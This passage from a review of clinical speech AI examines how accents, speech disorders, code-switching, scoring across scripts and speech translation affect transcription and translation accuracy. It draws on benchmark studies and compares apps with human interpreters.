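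Perhaps the most important difference is that Draper and colleagues scored notes. A note leaves out most of what people say, so many wrong words never reach it. The transcripts of accented speech contained errors, including confused small words, misplaced word boundaries and lost final sounds that affected negation. Sanni and colleagues found that transcription errors can have little effect on a summary's score. They had language models summarise the African-accented consultations from human transcripts and from Whisper's, in which nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. An AI judge gave GPT-4o's summaries 72.9% with the human transcripts and 71.0% with Whisper's. The score for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 69.4% to 62.4%.

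The two sets of findings can therefore both be right. Accents and dialects can greatly increase transcription errors while the average note changes little, especially if the sound is clear and the note-writing model is strong. But an omitted detail about work stress and a missing "not" each count as one error, so the total could stay the same while the errors for some speakers become more dangerous. Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who use scribes every day, and eight linked wrong terminology to conditions such as accents or unclear audio.

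### Speech disorders

Draper and colleagues found a much clearer effect for one kind of speech disorder. They gave the scribe public recordings of people with five types of speech impairment and measured the share of words it recognised. The recordings were not medical, so this part of the study tested transcripts, not notes. The scribe recognised nearly every word from people with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It did significantly worse (p < 0.001) with people who had a phonological impairment, who replace or leave out whole classes of sounds, for example by saying "tar" for "car". It also made many errors with people who had articulation problems.

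Like an accent, a phonological impairment can follow regular rules. Developers can collect recordings of an accent because millions of people may share it, but the pattern of an impairment can differ from one person to the next. An impairment can also make two real words sound the same, so that only context can show which one the speaker meant.

According to *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026), speech recognition is also much less accurate for people who stutter, people with neurodegenerative diseases, and people with dysarthria, whose speech is blurred by weak or poorly controlled muscles. Such patients are more common in clinics than in the audiobooks and online videos used to train recognisers. Tests that use healthy actors or exclude people who cannot speak clearly will not measure accuracy for these patients. Zolnoori's home-care study, for instance, included only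 patients whom nurses had judged able to communicate without help.

Some patients' unusual speech is itself a clinical finding. Repeated words can be a sign of cognitive impairment, but in the home-care recordings Amazon's general system correctly captured the repetition in only 37 of the 121 utterances that contained it. People with schizophrenia sometimes invent words, and a recogniser that replaces an invented word with a familiar one removes a symptom from the record. A psychiatrist who later reads the transcript cannot tell from it that the patient invented a word.

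## Switching between languages

A recogniser can also replace an ordinary word with a wrong one because the word comes from another language. Many people use two or more languages in one conversation, which linguists call code-switching. *Beyond Time Saved* describes it as normal in Singapore, where consultations mix English with Mandarin, Cantonese, Tamil or Malay. (Visits with an interpreter have a problem of their own, since AI scribes can copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found in simulated encounters.)

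### Switches and borrowed words

A patient who speaks Spanish and English may switch languages between sentences, as in "Me duele el pecho [my chest hurts]. It started last night," or within one, as in "Me duele el pecho when I climb stairs." *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers, describes switching within a sentence as the harder kind for speech software. There may be no pause to mark the change, and the second language may last for only one word.

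A borrowed word has become part of the speaker's main language. A Spanish cardiologist says "stent" in a Spanish sentence, and so may a patient who knows no English. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoSE-E* that the same word can be a switch for one speaker and a loanword for another, and that a recogniser has to get it right either way. In a language with its own script, a borrowed term may have two acceptable written forms, which makes transcripts harder to score.

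Languages can mix inside a single word. German doctors say that an artery is "gestentet", with a German prefix and ending around the English "stent". In *PIER*, Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on non-medical German speech and found an error rate of 45% on such hybrids and 30% on whole English words.

### How a switch causes errors

Many recognisers choose one language for a whole stretch of audio. Whisper starts its output with a marker for a single language. Microsoft's Azure service identifies the language again for each segment, but according to its documentation it can't change language within a sentence. In a non-medical example from *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), an Egyptian speaker said in Arabic, with the quoted words in English, that the team had to "commit" some code to the "main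 branch" before tomorrow's "deadline". Azure transcribed the sentence as English and turned the Arabic for "we have to do" into "Azam Neville".

Setting the language by hand moves the errors around. Ugan and colleagues tried three settings for Whisper large-v3 on Spanish speech with English words in it:

| Language setting | WER, all words | Error rate, English words |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 29.4% | 36.4% |
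| Spanish | 30.6% | 59.9% |
| English | 42.6% | 33.3% |

The last column leaves out sentences in a single language. Choosing Spanish barely changed the overall WER, but it raised the error rate on English words by about two-thirds. A clinic that sets its software to the patient's main language could lose English diagnoses and drug names in the same way, with little change in the overall WER.

The recogniser may also write a similar-sounding word from the wrong language. If it rates Hindi words as more likely, it can output a Hindi word even when an English one fits the sound better.

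In *Beyond Word Error Rate: A Switch-Aware Evaluation*, Okocha and Grant (2026) measured errors at the point where speakers switch languages, using 2,000 short non-medical recordings that mix English and Yoruba, a Nigerian language. The stronger systems got the first word wrong 95% to 100% of the time when speakers switched into Yoruba, compared with 40% to 53% when they switched back into English. About 70% of all errors were wrong words rather than missing ones, so the transcript would look complete. But these systems got almost every Yoruba word wrong, even away from a switch, so the test measures how poorly they recognize Yoruba at least as much as how they handle switching.

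Some models translate mixed speech instead of transcribing it. OpenAI trained Whisper both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, and mixed speech can trigger the wrong task. *Casablanca* (2024) reports that Whisper large-v3, with its language set to English, translated mixed Arabic speech even though the researchers had set it to transcribe. In tests that Gupta and colleagues published in September 2026, Whisper large-v3-turbo still picked one language and translated the rest into English, which gave it a WER of 149% on Mandarin–English speech. A translation may keep the patient's meaning, but a clinician reading it would have no sign that the patient had used other words or that the software might have mistranslated them.

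Okocha and Grant found that Qwen2-Audio, a general audio model, copied part of its instructions into the transcript in about a third of cases. Rewording the instructions nearly eliminated this error.

Diarization software can also mistake a change of language for a change of speaker. *DASHA* gives an example in which a Hindi speaker says "madam" and a standard diarizer inserts a new speaker in the middle of the turn. That diarizer had learned speech sounds mostly from English read aloud. A replacement built on a model trained on 143 languages cut the time assigned to the wrong speaker during English words from 1.62% to 0.89%. The two diarizers also differed in other ways, so the wider range of languages may not explain the whole improvement. The paper gives no matching figure for Hindi words, so it doesn't establish that switches cause more speaker errors than other moments.

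### Error rates for the switched words

In most mixed speech, one language supplies most of the words, so WER mainly measures accuracy in that language. Ugan and colleagues proposed the point-of-interest error rate (PIER), which counts only the words that matter to the question, in this case the switched ones:

$$\text{PIER} = \frac{S_{\text{switched}} + D_{\text{switched}} + I_{\text{switched}}}{N_{\text{switched}}}$$

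If a patient speaks 18 words of Hindi and two of English, and the recogniser gets only the English words wrong, the word error rate (WER) is 10%, but the point-of-interest error rate (PIER), which here counts only the English words, is 100%.

WER and PIER can move in opposite directions. Ugan and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Spanish sentences and English sentences, but no sentences that mixed them. The model's WER on mixed speech improved from 29.4% to 27.9%, while its PIER worsened from 36.4% to 50.8%. The same method for Arabic and English cut WER from 52.8% to 39.7% but left PIER almost unchanged (59.0% to 57.2%). Training on each language separately therefore doesn't always worsen recognition of the switched words, but in both cases WER made that recognition look much better than it was.

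Medical speech has the same problem. For *ViMedCSS*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) collected 34.6 hours of clips from Vietnamese medical videos on YouTube. Each clip has at least one term in English or another foreign form, such as "peptide" or "leukotriene". They set aside clips with terms that occurred only once or twice in the collection, and kept those terms out of the training data.

| System | WER, all words | Error rate, foreign terms | Error rate, rare foreign terms |
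|---|---|---|---|
| VietASR, built for Vietnamese | 27.6% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 34.5% | 46.7% | 50.1% |
| PhoWhisper-small, a Vietnamese version of Whisper | 36.3% | 62.6% | 66.0% |
| PhoWhisper-small, fine-tuned on the clips | 23.7% | 19.5% | 57.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the system with the lowest word error rate was worse than Whisper at recognizing the foreign terms. Fine-tuning cut the error rate on terms in the training data by more than two-thirds, but it helped much less with terms outside the training data. The model seems to have learned particular words more than a general skill, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model this way could expect errors on the name of each new drug.

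Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving the software a list of expected terms. Correcting the finished transcript against the list nearly halved the error rate on foreign terms, to 32.9%, but raised overall WER by three points. The list contained exactly the terms that occurred in the test, which a clinic could not know in advance.

The recordings are lectures and explainers, not consultations. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the transcripts used as the correct answers, and annotators checked the wording of a sample of 500, so some of the counted errors may come from mistakes in those transcripts.

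### Health conversations in rural India

Recordings of real care with mixed languages are scarce, but the psychiatric interviews that Kumar and colleagues tested are one example. The earlier *Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition for Nursing Record Documentation* (2022) used Mandarin–English nursing handovers and found WERs of 31% to 34%, but its clinical test had only 1,159 words.

DISPLACE-M is much larger. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (Dhanya E, Meena and colleagues, 2026) describes about 55 hours of real conversations from the Indian states of Haryana and Bihar. Eighty community health workers recorded them on mobile phones in health centres, schools, homes and village meeting places. People mostly spoke Hindi, but they also switched into English and used regional dialects such as Bhojpuri and Magahi. The health workers were not physicians, although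 the DASHA paper calls the speakers doctors and patients. The health workers asked about matters such as fever, pregnancy and blood tests, so the conversations resemble consultations, though perhaps with fewer technical terms.

The organisers ran a public challenge between January and February 2026. These are results on ten hours of recordings that the entrants had not seen, with tcpWER as the speaker-attributed measure:

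| System | WER | tcpWER |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 18.15% | 18.63% |
| IndicConformer, fine-tuned on DISPLACE-M | 19.01% | 20.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.60% | not reported |
| Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned on DISPLACE-M | 23.60% | 26.32% |
| Sarvam Saaras v3 | 24.60% | 26.63% |
| IndicConformer, as released | 25.56% | 26.78% |

IndicConformer is an open recogniser for 22 Indian languages. After fine-tuning on the 25 hours of development recordings that the organisers released, it matched Gemini, a far larger general model. For most systems, tcpWER, which also counts speaker-labelling errors, is only one or two points above WER. This suggests that misheard words caused more errors than wrong speaker labels. Labelling was comparatively easy because each conversation had only two speakers.

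DASHA is a cascade that diarizes the conversation, transcribes each person's speech and then lists the patient's medical conditions. Its developers began with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and improved it in steps, measuring tcpWER after each one:

| Step | tcpWER |
|---|---|
| As released | 27.66% |
| Fine-tuned on about 1,800 hours of general Hindi | 26.02% |
| Several saved versions of the model averaged | 25.73% |
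| Fine-tuned on DISPLACE-M | 19.61% |
| Spelling and punctuation made uniform | 19.27% |
| Transcript corrected by GPT-4.1 | 18.59% |

Training on about 21 hours of health conversations cut the error rate by 6.1 points, from 25.73% to 19.61%, while 1,800 hours of general Hindi had cut it by only 1.6 points. The smaller set matched the test recordings in phones, rooms, rapid turn-taking, medical vocabulary and mix of languages. It also matched the transcribers' habits, such as how they spelled English words in Hindi script, so part of the gain may come from reproducing their spelling. The developers recommend that a person review GPT-4.1's corrections in clinical use, because the model could add or remove content.

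To check whether recognition had also improved for switched words, the developers listed 372 English-origin words, which made up 1,517 (4.65%) of the words spoken in the development recordings. IndicConformer had an error rate of 28.19% on these words, and Qwen3-ASR had 29.12% after its general Hindi training. The paper presents this as a sign that training on one language can worsen recognition of switched words. But it compares two different models and gives no switched-word score for Qwen3-ASR before its Hindi training. The difference is also about 14 words. The Spanish–English experiment by Ugan and colleagues is better evidence for the claim because it tested one model before and after training.

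The Hindi-trained model left out fewer English words than IndicConformer (2.1% against 4.7%) but replaced more with other words (25.5% against 22.4%). The developers suggest that it turned English words into similar-sounding Hindi ones. Such substitutions may be worse than omissions in a medical record.

The full DASHA system had an error rate of 21.58% on the switched words. The developers list this figure for reference only, and it is probably too optimistic because it comes from the development recordings, most of which they had used to train the system. For unseen recordings, *DASHA* reports error rates for all words together but not for the switched ones.

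### Does a better transcript give better medical information?

DASHA's last step produces a list of conditions, which the developers compared with a reference list using ROUGE-1. This measures how many words two texts share, as an F1 score out of 100. To find out which part of the cascade mattered most, they replaced the diarizer and the recogniser separately and gave every version of the transcript to the same language model, Gemma 3 12B.

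| Recogniser | Standard diarizer | Improved diarizer |
|---|---|---|
| IndicConformer | 25.16 | 23.72 |
| DASHA's adapted recogniser | 27.90 | 28.97 |

The better diarizer alone slightly reduced tcpWER but made the list worse. It improved the list only when combined with the better recogniser. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences of one or two points could be chance. Even so, a hospital can't assume that upgrading one component will improve the final output, and would need to retest the whole chain.

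A direct audio model did much better than any version of the cascade. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.60 when it worked from the recording alone and 28.60 when it worked from DASHA's transcripts. The best cascade result was 34.90, from Claude Opus 4.1 with six worked examples in its instructions. The recording may contain information that the transcript has lost, such as an English term that the recogniser turned into Hindi.

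The size of that advantage is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 34.5 on the development recordings from audio with no examples, so results vary widely between sets of conversations. Adding six examples to its instructions lowered its score on the unseen set to 38.78, and adding a list of permitted conditions lowered it to 31.68. ROUGE-1 is a crude measure of medical accuracy, since "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" share no words. The score also covers all the conditions in a conversation, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from handling English words better.

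Audio models that a clinic could run on its own computers were weaker. The best open model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, scored 30.9 on the development recordings, and Kimi-Audio mostly hallucinated its answers. A cascade of open models is therefore still useful where recordings must stay on site.

### When a correct word counts as an error

Korean clinicians use many English medical terms, and can write them in English letters or in Hangul, the Korean script. If the reference transcript uses one spelling and the software uses the other, WER counts an error even though both spellings stand for the same spoken word.

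Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Multiple Scripts Matter*, built a test called MultiClin to measure this. They translated 316 English doctor–patient dialogues into Korean, kept the English medical terms, and had a speech synthesiser read them with added echo and ventilation noise. In one dialogue, a patient asks how long to wear a brace:

그 brace는 얼마나 오래 착용해야하나요?

The sentence has five words, separated by spaces. The ending 는 marks the topic and attaches to "brace". In Hangul, "brace" is 브레이스, pronounced roughly "beu-re-i-seu". Suppose that three recognisers differ only in that word:

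| Output | Meaning | WER, English spelling only | WER, either spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| brace는 | brace | 0% | 0% |
| 브레이스는 | brace | 1/5 = 20% | 0% |
| 브레이크는 | brake | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |

If scoring accepts only the English spelling of "brace", a correct transcription in Hangul counts as an error, just as "brake" would. Accepting either spelling fixes this while still counting "brake" as an error.

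When Seo and colleagues accepted either written form of medical terms, numbers and units, Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER fell from 28.28% to 15.78%. Nearly half of its apparent errors were therefore differences in script, almost all in medical terms. WER also fell for Whisper large-v3, from 36.57% to 27.91%, and for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 41.83% to 37.01%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and Qwen grew from 14 to 21 percentage points. The voices were synthetic, so the figures are better evidence of how scoring affects WER than of accuracy in a Korean clinic.

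When Whisper large-v3 was fine-tuned with every term in Hangul, its WER was 17.5% on the dialogues held back for testing. The WER was 48.5% with half the terms in Hangul and half in English letters, and 54.4% with every term in English letters. Seo and colleagues conclude that inconsistent spelling confuses the model, but that doesn't explain the worst result, because the all-English spelling was just as consistent as the all-Hangul spelling. Changing script in the middle of a sentence may itself be difficult for the model.

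Other languages have the same scoring problem. *CS-FLEURS* (2025) found that Whisper's character error rate was about three times as high for language pairs with different scripts as for pairs that share a script. Some of that gap may come from real difficulty and some from spelling. False errors can occur even within one script. DASHA's small gain from uniform spelling came partly from Hindi characters that look identical but are encoded differently.

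A different script can still cause problems. Abdoli and colleagues note that software used later may require one form, and a search of the record for a drug's English name could miss the same name in another script.

### Commercial systems on Arabic, Persian and German

In May 2026, Abdoli and colleagues at the data company Perle AI ran the widest recent comparison of commercial systems on mixed speech, though it was not clinical. They chose 300 difficult utterances each for Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian and German, all mixed with English. The words came from real conversations, mostly about work, technology and daily life, but hired speakers performed them in quiet rooms.

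| System | Mean WER | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 13.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.6% | 9.7% | 45.2% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 39.4% | 4.4% | 61.5% |
| Azure Speech | 43.6% | 17.1% | 52.2% |

(Deepgram Nova-3 had a WER of 5.0% on German, the only one of these languages it supports for mixed speech.)

The last two columns mostly compare languages, so they don't establish that denser switching causes more errors. The difficulty score depends heavily on changes of script, and German and English share a script, so German utterances could score at most 4 out of 10 and must have filled most of the easiest quarter. Azure's WER was 17.1% on both that quarter and German.

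False errors inflate the Arabic and Persian figures too. One Egyptian speaker described a strange bug in the system that was logging users out. ElevenLabs got every word right, but its WER for the sentence was 46.7%. It wrote "system" in English letters where the reference transcript used Arabic letters, and "log out" where the reference had "logout".

Abdoli and colleagues therefore also used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words and gives a score that is in practice at most 1. It ranked the systems in the same order as WER for Arabic and Persian, so ElevenLabs's lead there isn't only due to spelling. They also argue that WER exaggerates the gaps about threefold, because ElevenLabs and Google were 46.6 percentage points apart in WER on Egyptian Arabic but only 0.135 apart in BERTScore. However, the two scales aren't comparable in that way. Azure's mostly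 nonsensical "Azam Neville" transcript still had a BERTScore of 0.678, so a difference of 0.135 can be large.

The test has some relevance to clinics. Abdoli and colleagues say that in their experience, an Arabic sentence with one or two English technical terms is the usual pattern in Gulf support calls, including those about healthcare.

Gupta and colleagues found much lower error rates when synthetic voices made workplace requests in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin mixed with English. The three best systems had WERs of 2% to 9%, and switching added only about two to five percentage points over the same request in one language. Most of the added errors left the meaning intact, but the harmful ones were often in names and codes. Every system transcribed the computer name "host-2854" correctly in plain English and plain French but got it wrong in mixed speech, in one case writing "host2win54".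 The rest of a sentence also gives little help in recovering a patient number or an unusual dose, though the test included neither.

Real speech in languages with less training data is much harder to transcribe. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on 61 hours of everyday speech that mixed English with 16 African languages and varieties. The best system had an average WER of 35.93%, and no system got below 24% on any language. Training aimed at African languages predicted accuracy better than model size or the number of languages the developers said a model supported.

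## Speech translation and visits with an interpreter

People who switch between languages usually share at least one with the clinician. When a patient and clinician share none, they have to communicate through an interpreter or speech translation software, which turns speech in one language into text or a synthetic voice in another.

### One misheard word in two designs

Suppose a patient says "Tomo sesenta miligramos" ("I take sixty milligrams") and a noise covers the second "s" in "sesenta". The Spanish word for seventy, "setenta", differs only in that consonant.

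A cascade recognises the Spanish words first and then translates them. Le-Duc, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMed-ST*, write the two steps as

$$\hat{f} = \arg\max_{f} P(f \mid x) \qquad \hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} P(e \mid \hat{f})$$

where $x$ is the recording, $f$ is a possible Spanish sentence, $e$ is a possible English one, and "arg max" picks the most probable. If the recogniser gives "setenta" 55% and "sesenta" 45%, it passes on only "setenta". The translator then produces "I take seventy milligrams", which is a correct translation of the wrong sentence. The near tie has disappeared.

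A direct audio model goes from sound to English in one step:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} P(e \mid x)$$

A model that translates Spanish speech directly into English doesn't have to settle on a Spanish transcript first, so both "sesenta" (sixty) and "setenta" (seventy) can remain possible when it chooses the English number. If the patient adds "two thirty-milligram tablets", the model could in principle use that to choose "sixty". But it can also output "seventy" by mistake, and then there is no Spanish transcript for anyone to check.

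A transcript also loses tone of voice. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, Hudelson and Chappuis (2024) observed real consultations in Geneva that used Microsoft's translation app, a cascade system. When a speaker marked a question only by intonation, as in "You don't have hypertension?", the app translated it as a statement. A direct audio model receives the rising pitch but may not use it.

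### Why a fluent translation hides the error

Translation software produces well-formed sentences even from a faulty transcript, so a mistake that would look odd in the Spanish transcript can sound normal in English. A clinician who hears "I take seventy milligrams" has no reason to doubt it and can't compare it with the Spanish. The patient knows what they said but can't judge the English.

Some apps show speakers a transcript in their own language so they can catch mistakes. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) tested this feature of Google Translate between February and April 2023. Professional interpreters played a sick child's caregiver, and bilingual clinicians played an English-speaking physician. If the transcript was wrong, the speaker could repeat the passage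 up to twice. The percentages are out of 109 passages in each language.

| Language | Right first time | Right after repeats | Wrong and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 4.6% |
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 11.0% |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 10.1% |

Recognition errors, such as "Italy won" for "little one", were visible in the transcript, but errors in the translation itself were not. An Urdu-speaking caregiver said that the child would normally have had two or three extra diapers. The Urdu transcript was correct, but the English translation was "between one and 2000 diapers". The French "il est vraiment enrhumé" (he has a bad cold) was translated as "he is really pissed off".

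These participants could read the screen and knew they were looking for mistakes. In Geneva, two patients who could not read became visibly upset while trying to use the app, and the clinicians called in an interpreter. Google has changed its software since 2023, so the error rates are dated, but speakers who check a transcript in their own language still can't see mistakes made after transcription.

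Brandenberger and colleagues also report that regional varieties of Arabic and Chinese made the app less accurate, but give no separate error rates. They did not test noise or overlapping talk.

### Translating before the sentence ends

Live translation can begin before the speaker finishes. For each word $e_i$ of the translation, the software has only the audio that has arrived so far:

$$P(e_i \mid e_{<i},\, x_{\leq g(i)})$$

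Here $e_{<i}$ is the translation before word $i$, and $g(i)$ is the time at which the software commits to word $i$. Committing earlier shortens the delay, but the word is then based on less of the spoken sentence.

A German-speaking patient might say "Ich nehme die Tabletten seit Montag nicht mehr", which means "I stopped taking the tablets on Monday". Up to "Montag", the sentence means "I have been taking the tablets since Monday", and the final words, "nicht mehr", reverse it. Software that translates before the sentence ends may therefore give the clinician the opposite meaning. Software that displays text can replace the error, but software that speaks the translation can correct it only after the clinician has heard it. Processing speech before the sentence ends can also make recognition less accurate, because later words often help to identify an unclear earlier one.

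Waiting for the end of a turn avoids this problem but slows the conversation. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 9.7 seconds per message for LingualAI, a cascade that researchers at UTHealth Houston built for clinics. A ten-second wait after every turn would be noticeable, although the paper describes the delay as within the usual pause in conversation. The clinical tests in this section don't measure how much accuracy a system loses when it translates before a sentence ends.

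### Which design is more accurate?

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades with 10 systems that translate directly from sound, using 16 collections of non-medical speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but two recent direct systems, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in some conditions. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the test excluded the largest commercial systems.

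The results for English YouTube clips with background noise show how much a cascade depends on its recogniser. The researchers paired four recognisers with three language models and scored the translations with xCOMET, which estimates translation quality on a scale up to 100.

| Recogniser | Translated by Aya | Translated by Gemma 3 | Translated by Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 66.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
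| Canary | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| OWSM | 53.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Seamless | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

Changing the translator shifted the score by at most 2.3 points, while changing the recogniser shifted it by up to 30. The clips lasted 30 to 50 seconds, so their length, as well as the noise, may have reduced some recognisers' accuracy. Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, which worked directly from the audio, scored 66.3 and 65.2.

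The type of noise mattered, as it does for transcription. When Papi and colleagues added babble from many voices to clean recordings, the Whisper cascades' scores fell by roughly half. Other background noise cut them by about a tenth.

Direct audio models may have an advantage with unfamiliar pronunciation. Thirty-six people read the same passages in standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. Scores were 32% to 49% lower on the dialects for the cascades, but only 18% lower for Voxtral and 20% lower for Qwen3-Omni, which are direct models. The reason may be that a cascade transcribes the dialect into the wrong Chinese characters and then translates those. But a small drop doesn't prove that a system handles dialects well. OWSM's score fell only 1.8% when it translated directly, but it was among the worst systems on ordinary speech.

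*The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) also found that cascades led among open models on speech with hesitations and self-corrections, while commercial systems scored highest overall.

In *MultiMed-ST*, Le-Duc and colleagues made the comparison using recordings of real medical conversations in English, Vietnamese, German, French and Chinese. For the cascade, they fine-tuned Whisper-small to recognise speech and M2M100 to translate the text. They also fine-tuned Whisper to translate speech directly. They measured translation quality mainly with BLEU, which scores the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for translation into English.

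| Source language | Recogniser's WER | Cascade given the correct transcript | Cascade given the recognised transcript | Whisper translating directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.3% | 44.8 | 33.7 | 37.3 |
| Vietnamese | 29.6% | 23.0 | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Chinese | 31.3% (characters) | 21.7 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| French | 45.7% | 43.7 | 25.7 | 26.1 |

Recognition errors lowered the cascade's translation score by about a quarter to two-fifths, with the largest loss in French, where recognition was worst. A larger recogniser didn't always help. With Whisper-large-v2, the WER in Vietnamese was 62.6% and the translation score fell to 10.9.

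Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that cascades significantly outperform direct models. That holds for the best cascades and for most language pairs, but in the table, direct translation beat this cascade in German and roughly matched it in French and Chinese. The models are also old now. The recordings cover 16 accents and ten recording conditions, but the paper doesn't break down translation quality by accent, noise or overlapping talk.

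### Software compared with human interpreters

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, tested Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026. They took 14 passages, averaging 79 words, from physicians' speech in real outpatient visits. The app and human interpreters translated each passage from English into six languages. Other translators put the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which translations were the app's judged whether the errors mattered medically.

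| Language | Google Translate: clinically wrong passages | Interpreter: clinically wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

One physician's phrase, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who followed the second version could take a medicine on the wrong days.

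Google Translate probably had easier audio than the interpreters. An investigator read the passages into a phone, with every "um" left in, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. The test therefore didn't expose the app to the physicians' accents, clinic noise or overlapping talk. It also covered only what physicians said. In the earlier paediatric test, Google Translate was more accurate when translating from English than into English, so patients' speech might have produced more errors.

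The interpreters' figures are less certain than the gap suggests, because each language had only one interpreter. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four clinically significant errors. The interpreters had completed four-week training courses, but none was nationally certified. Translating everything back into English could also have introduced errors into both sets of results.

LingualAI came closer to matching the human interpreters it was compared with. Singh and colleagues had native speakers of English and Spanish record 33 scripted lines from ear, nose and throat visits. LingualAI and certified interpreters translated the lines in both directions, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the translations from 1 to 5. Before the test, the researchers decided to call LingualAI "non-inferior" on a measure if the ratings showed convincingly that it was less than 0.30 points behind the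 interpreters.

| Measure | Interpreters | LingualAI | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 4.81 | 4.75 | yes |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 | yes |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 | no |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 | no |
| Clinical confidence | 4.82 | 4.22 | no |

Average ratings are a weak test of safety. If one line out of 33 reversed the patient's meaning and scored 1 instead of 5, the average would fall by only 0.12, well inside the margin. The raters also agreed only modestly with one another. The researchers were evaluating their own institution's product, and they did not test it with background noise, interruptions or regional dialects.

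LingualAI cost three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. Singh and colleagues still recommend it only as a supplement, partly because US rules generally require a qualified person for communication such as informed consent.

### Translation in real consultations

The Geneva study is the only one here in which patients spoke to the software during their own care. Clinicians used Microsoft Translator in 52 consultations and achieved their goals in 43, but they were satisfied with the communication in only 28. They felt they understood the patient well enough in 30 of 34 consultations with speakers of European languages, and in 7 of 18 with speakers of languages such as Arabic, Tamil and Turkish.

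Hudelson and Chappuis traced translation errors to hesitant speech, Maghrebi Arabic and mixed languages, among other causes. The app also turned "one, two, three" into "123". Speakers usually noticed an obvious error from the listener's frown or laugh and rephrased. But the researchers didn't check every translation, so they could have missed errors that sounded plausible, such as a wrong dose. Clinicians avoided using the app in consultations that they expected to be emotional or to involve informed consent.

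For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 cardiology and lung clinic visits in Taiwan. They typed the transcripts into GPT-4o and Google Translate between April and September 2025, and an assistant read them aloud to UD Talk, a captioning app. None of the systems received the original audio, so the study didn't test how they handle the accents, noise and overlapping talk of real visits.

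Eight medical interpreters rated 40 of the translated exchanges from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median rating of 5, and the other two systems each had a median of 2. The researchers had excluded exchanges that all three systems translated identically, so the gap would be smaller across whole visits. The study didn't compare the software with human interpreting.

GPT-4o handled broken speech better. When a relative stumbled over the words for "kidney index", a measure of kidney function, Google Translate produced something about the index finger of the kidney, while GPT-4o translated the term correctly. But when the relative said that the patient really couldn't have any more injections, GPT-4o wrote that someone had told them so. This turns the relative's own statement into reported advice, and a Japanese listener would have no reason to question it.

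Results for written translation can look much better. The review *Beyond translation* cites a test in which GPT-4 and Google Translate correctly translated more than 90% of sentences in discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. Those systems started from correct English text, so they had no speech recognition errors to carry into the translation.

### Interpreters' mistakes in AI-written notes

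A visit with a human interpreter still involves speech AI if an ambient scribe is recording. The scribe receives the patient's words in one language and the interpreter's version in another, and the two may not match in meaning.

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin and colleagues tested whether an interpreter's mistakes end up in the notes that AI scribes write. They scripted five Spanish–English visits containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted as patient, clinician and interpreter. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A advertised Spanish support, and vendor B used GPT-4o.

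| Interpreter errors | Vendor A carried over | Vendor B carried over |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 in interpreting the patient | 8 | 10 |
| 10 in interpreting the clinician | 3 | 2 |
| 9 omissions | 6 | 7 |
| 7 substitutions | 4 | 4 |
| 4 additions | 1 | 1 |

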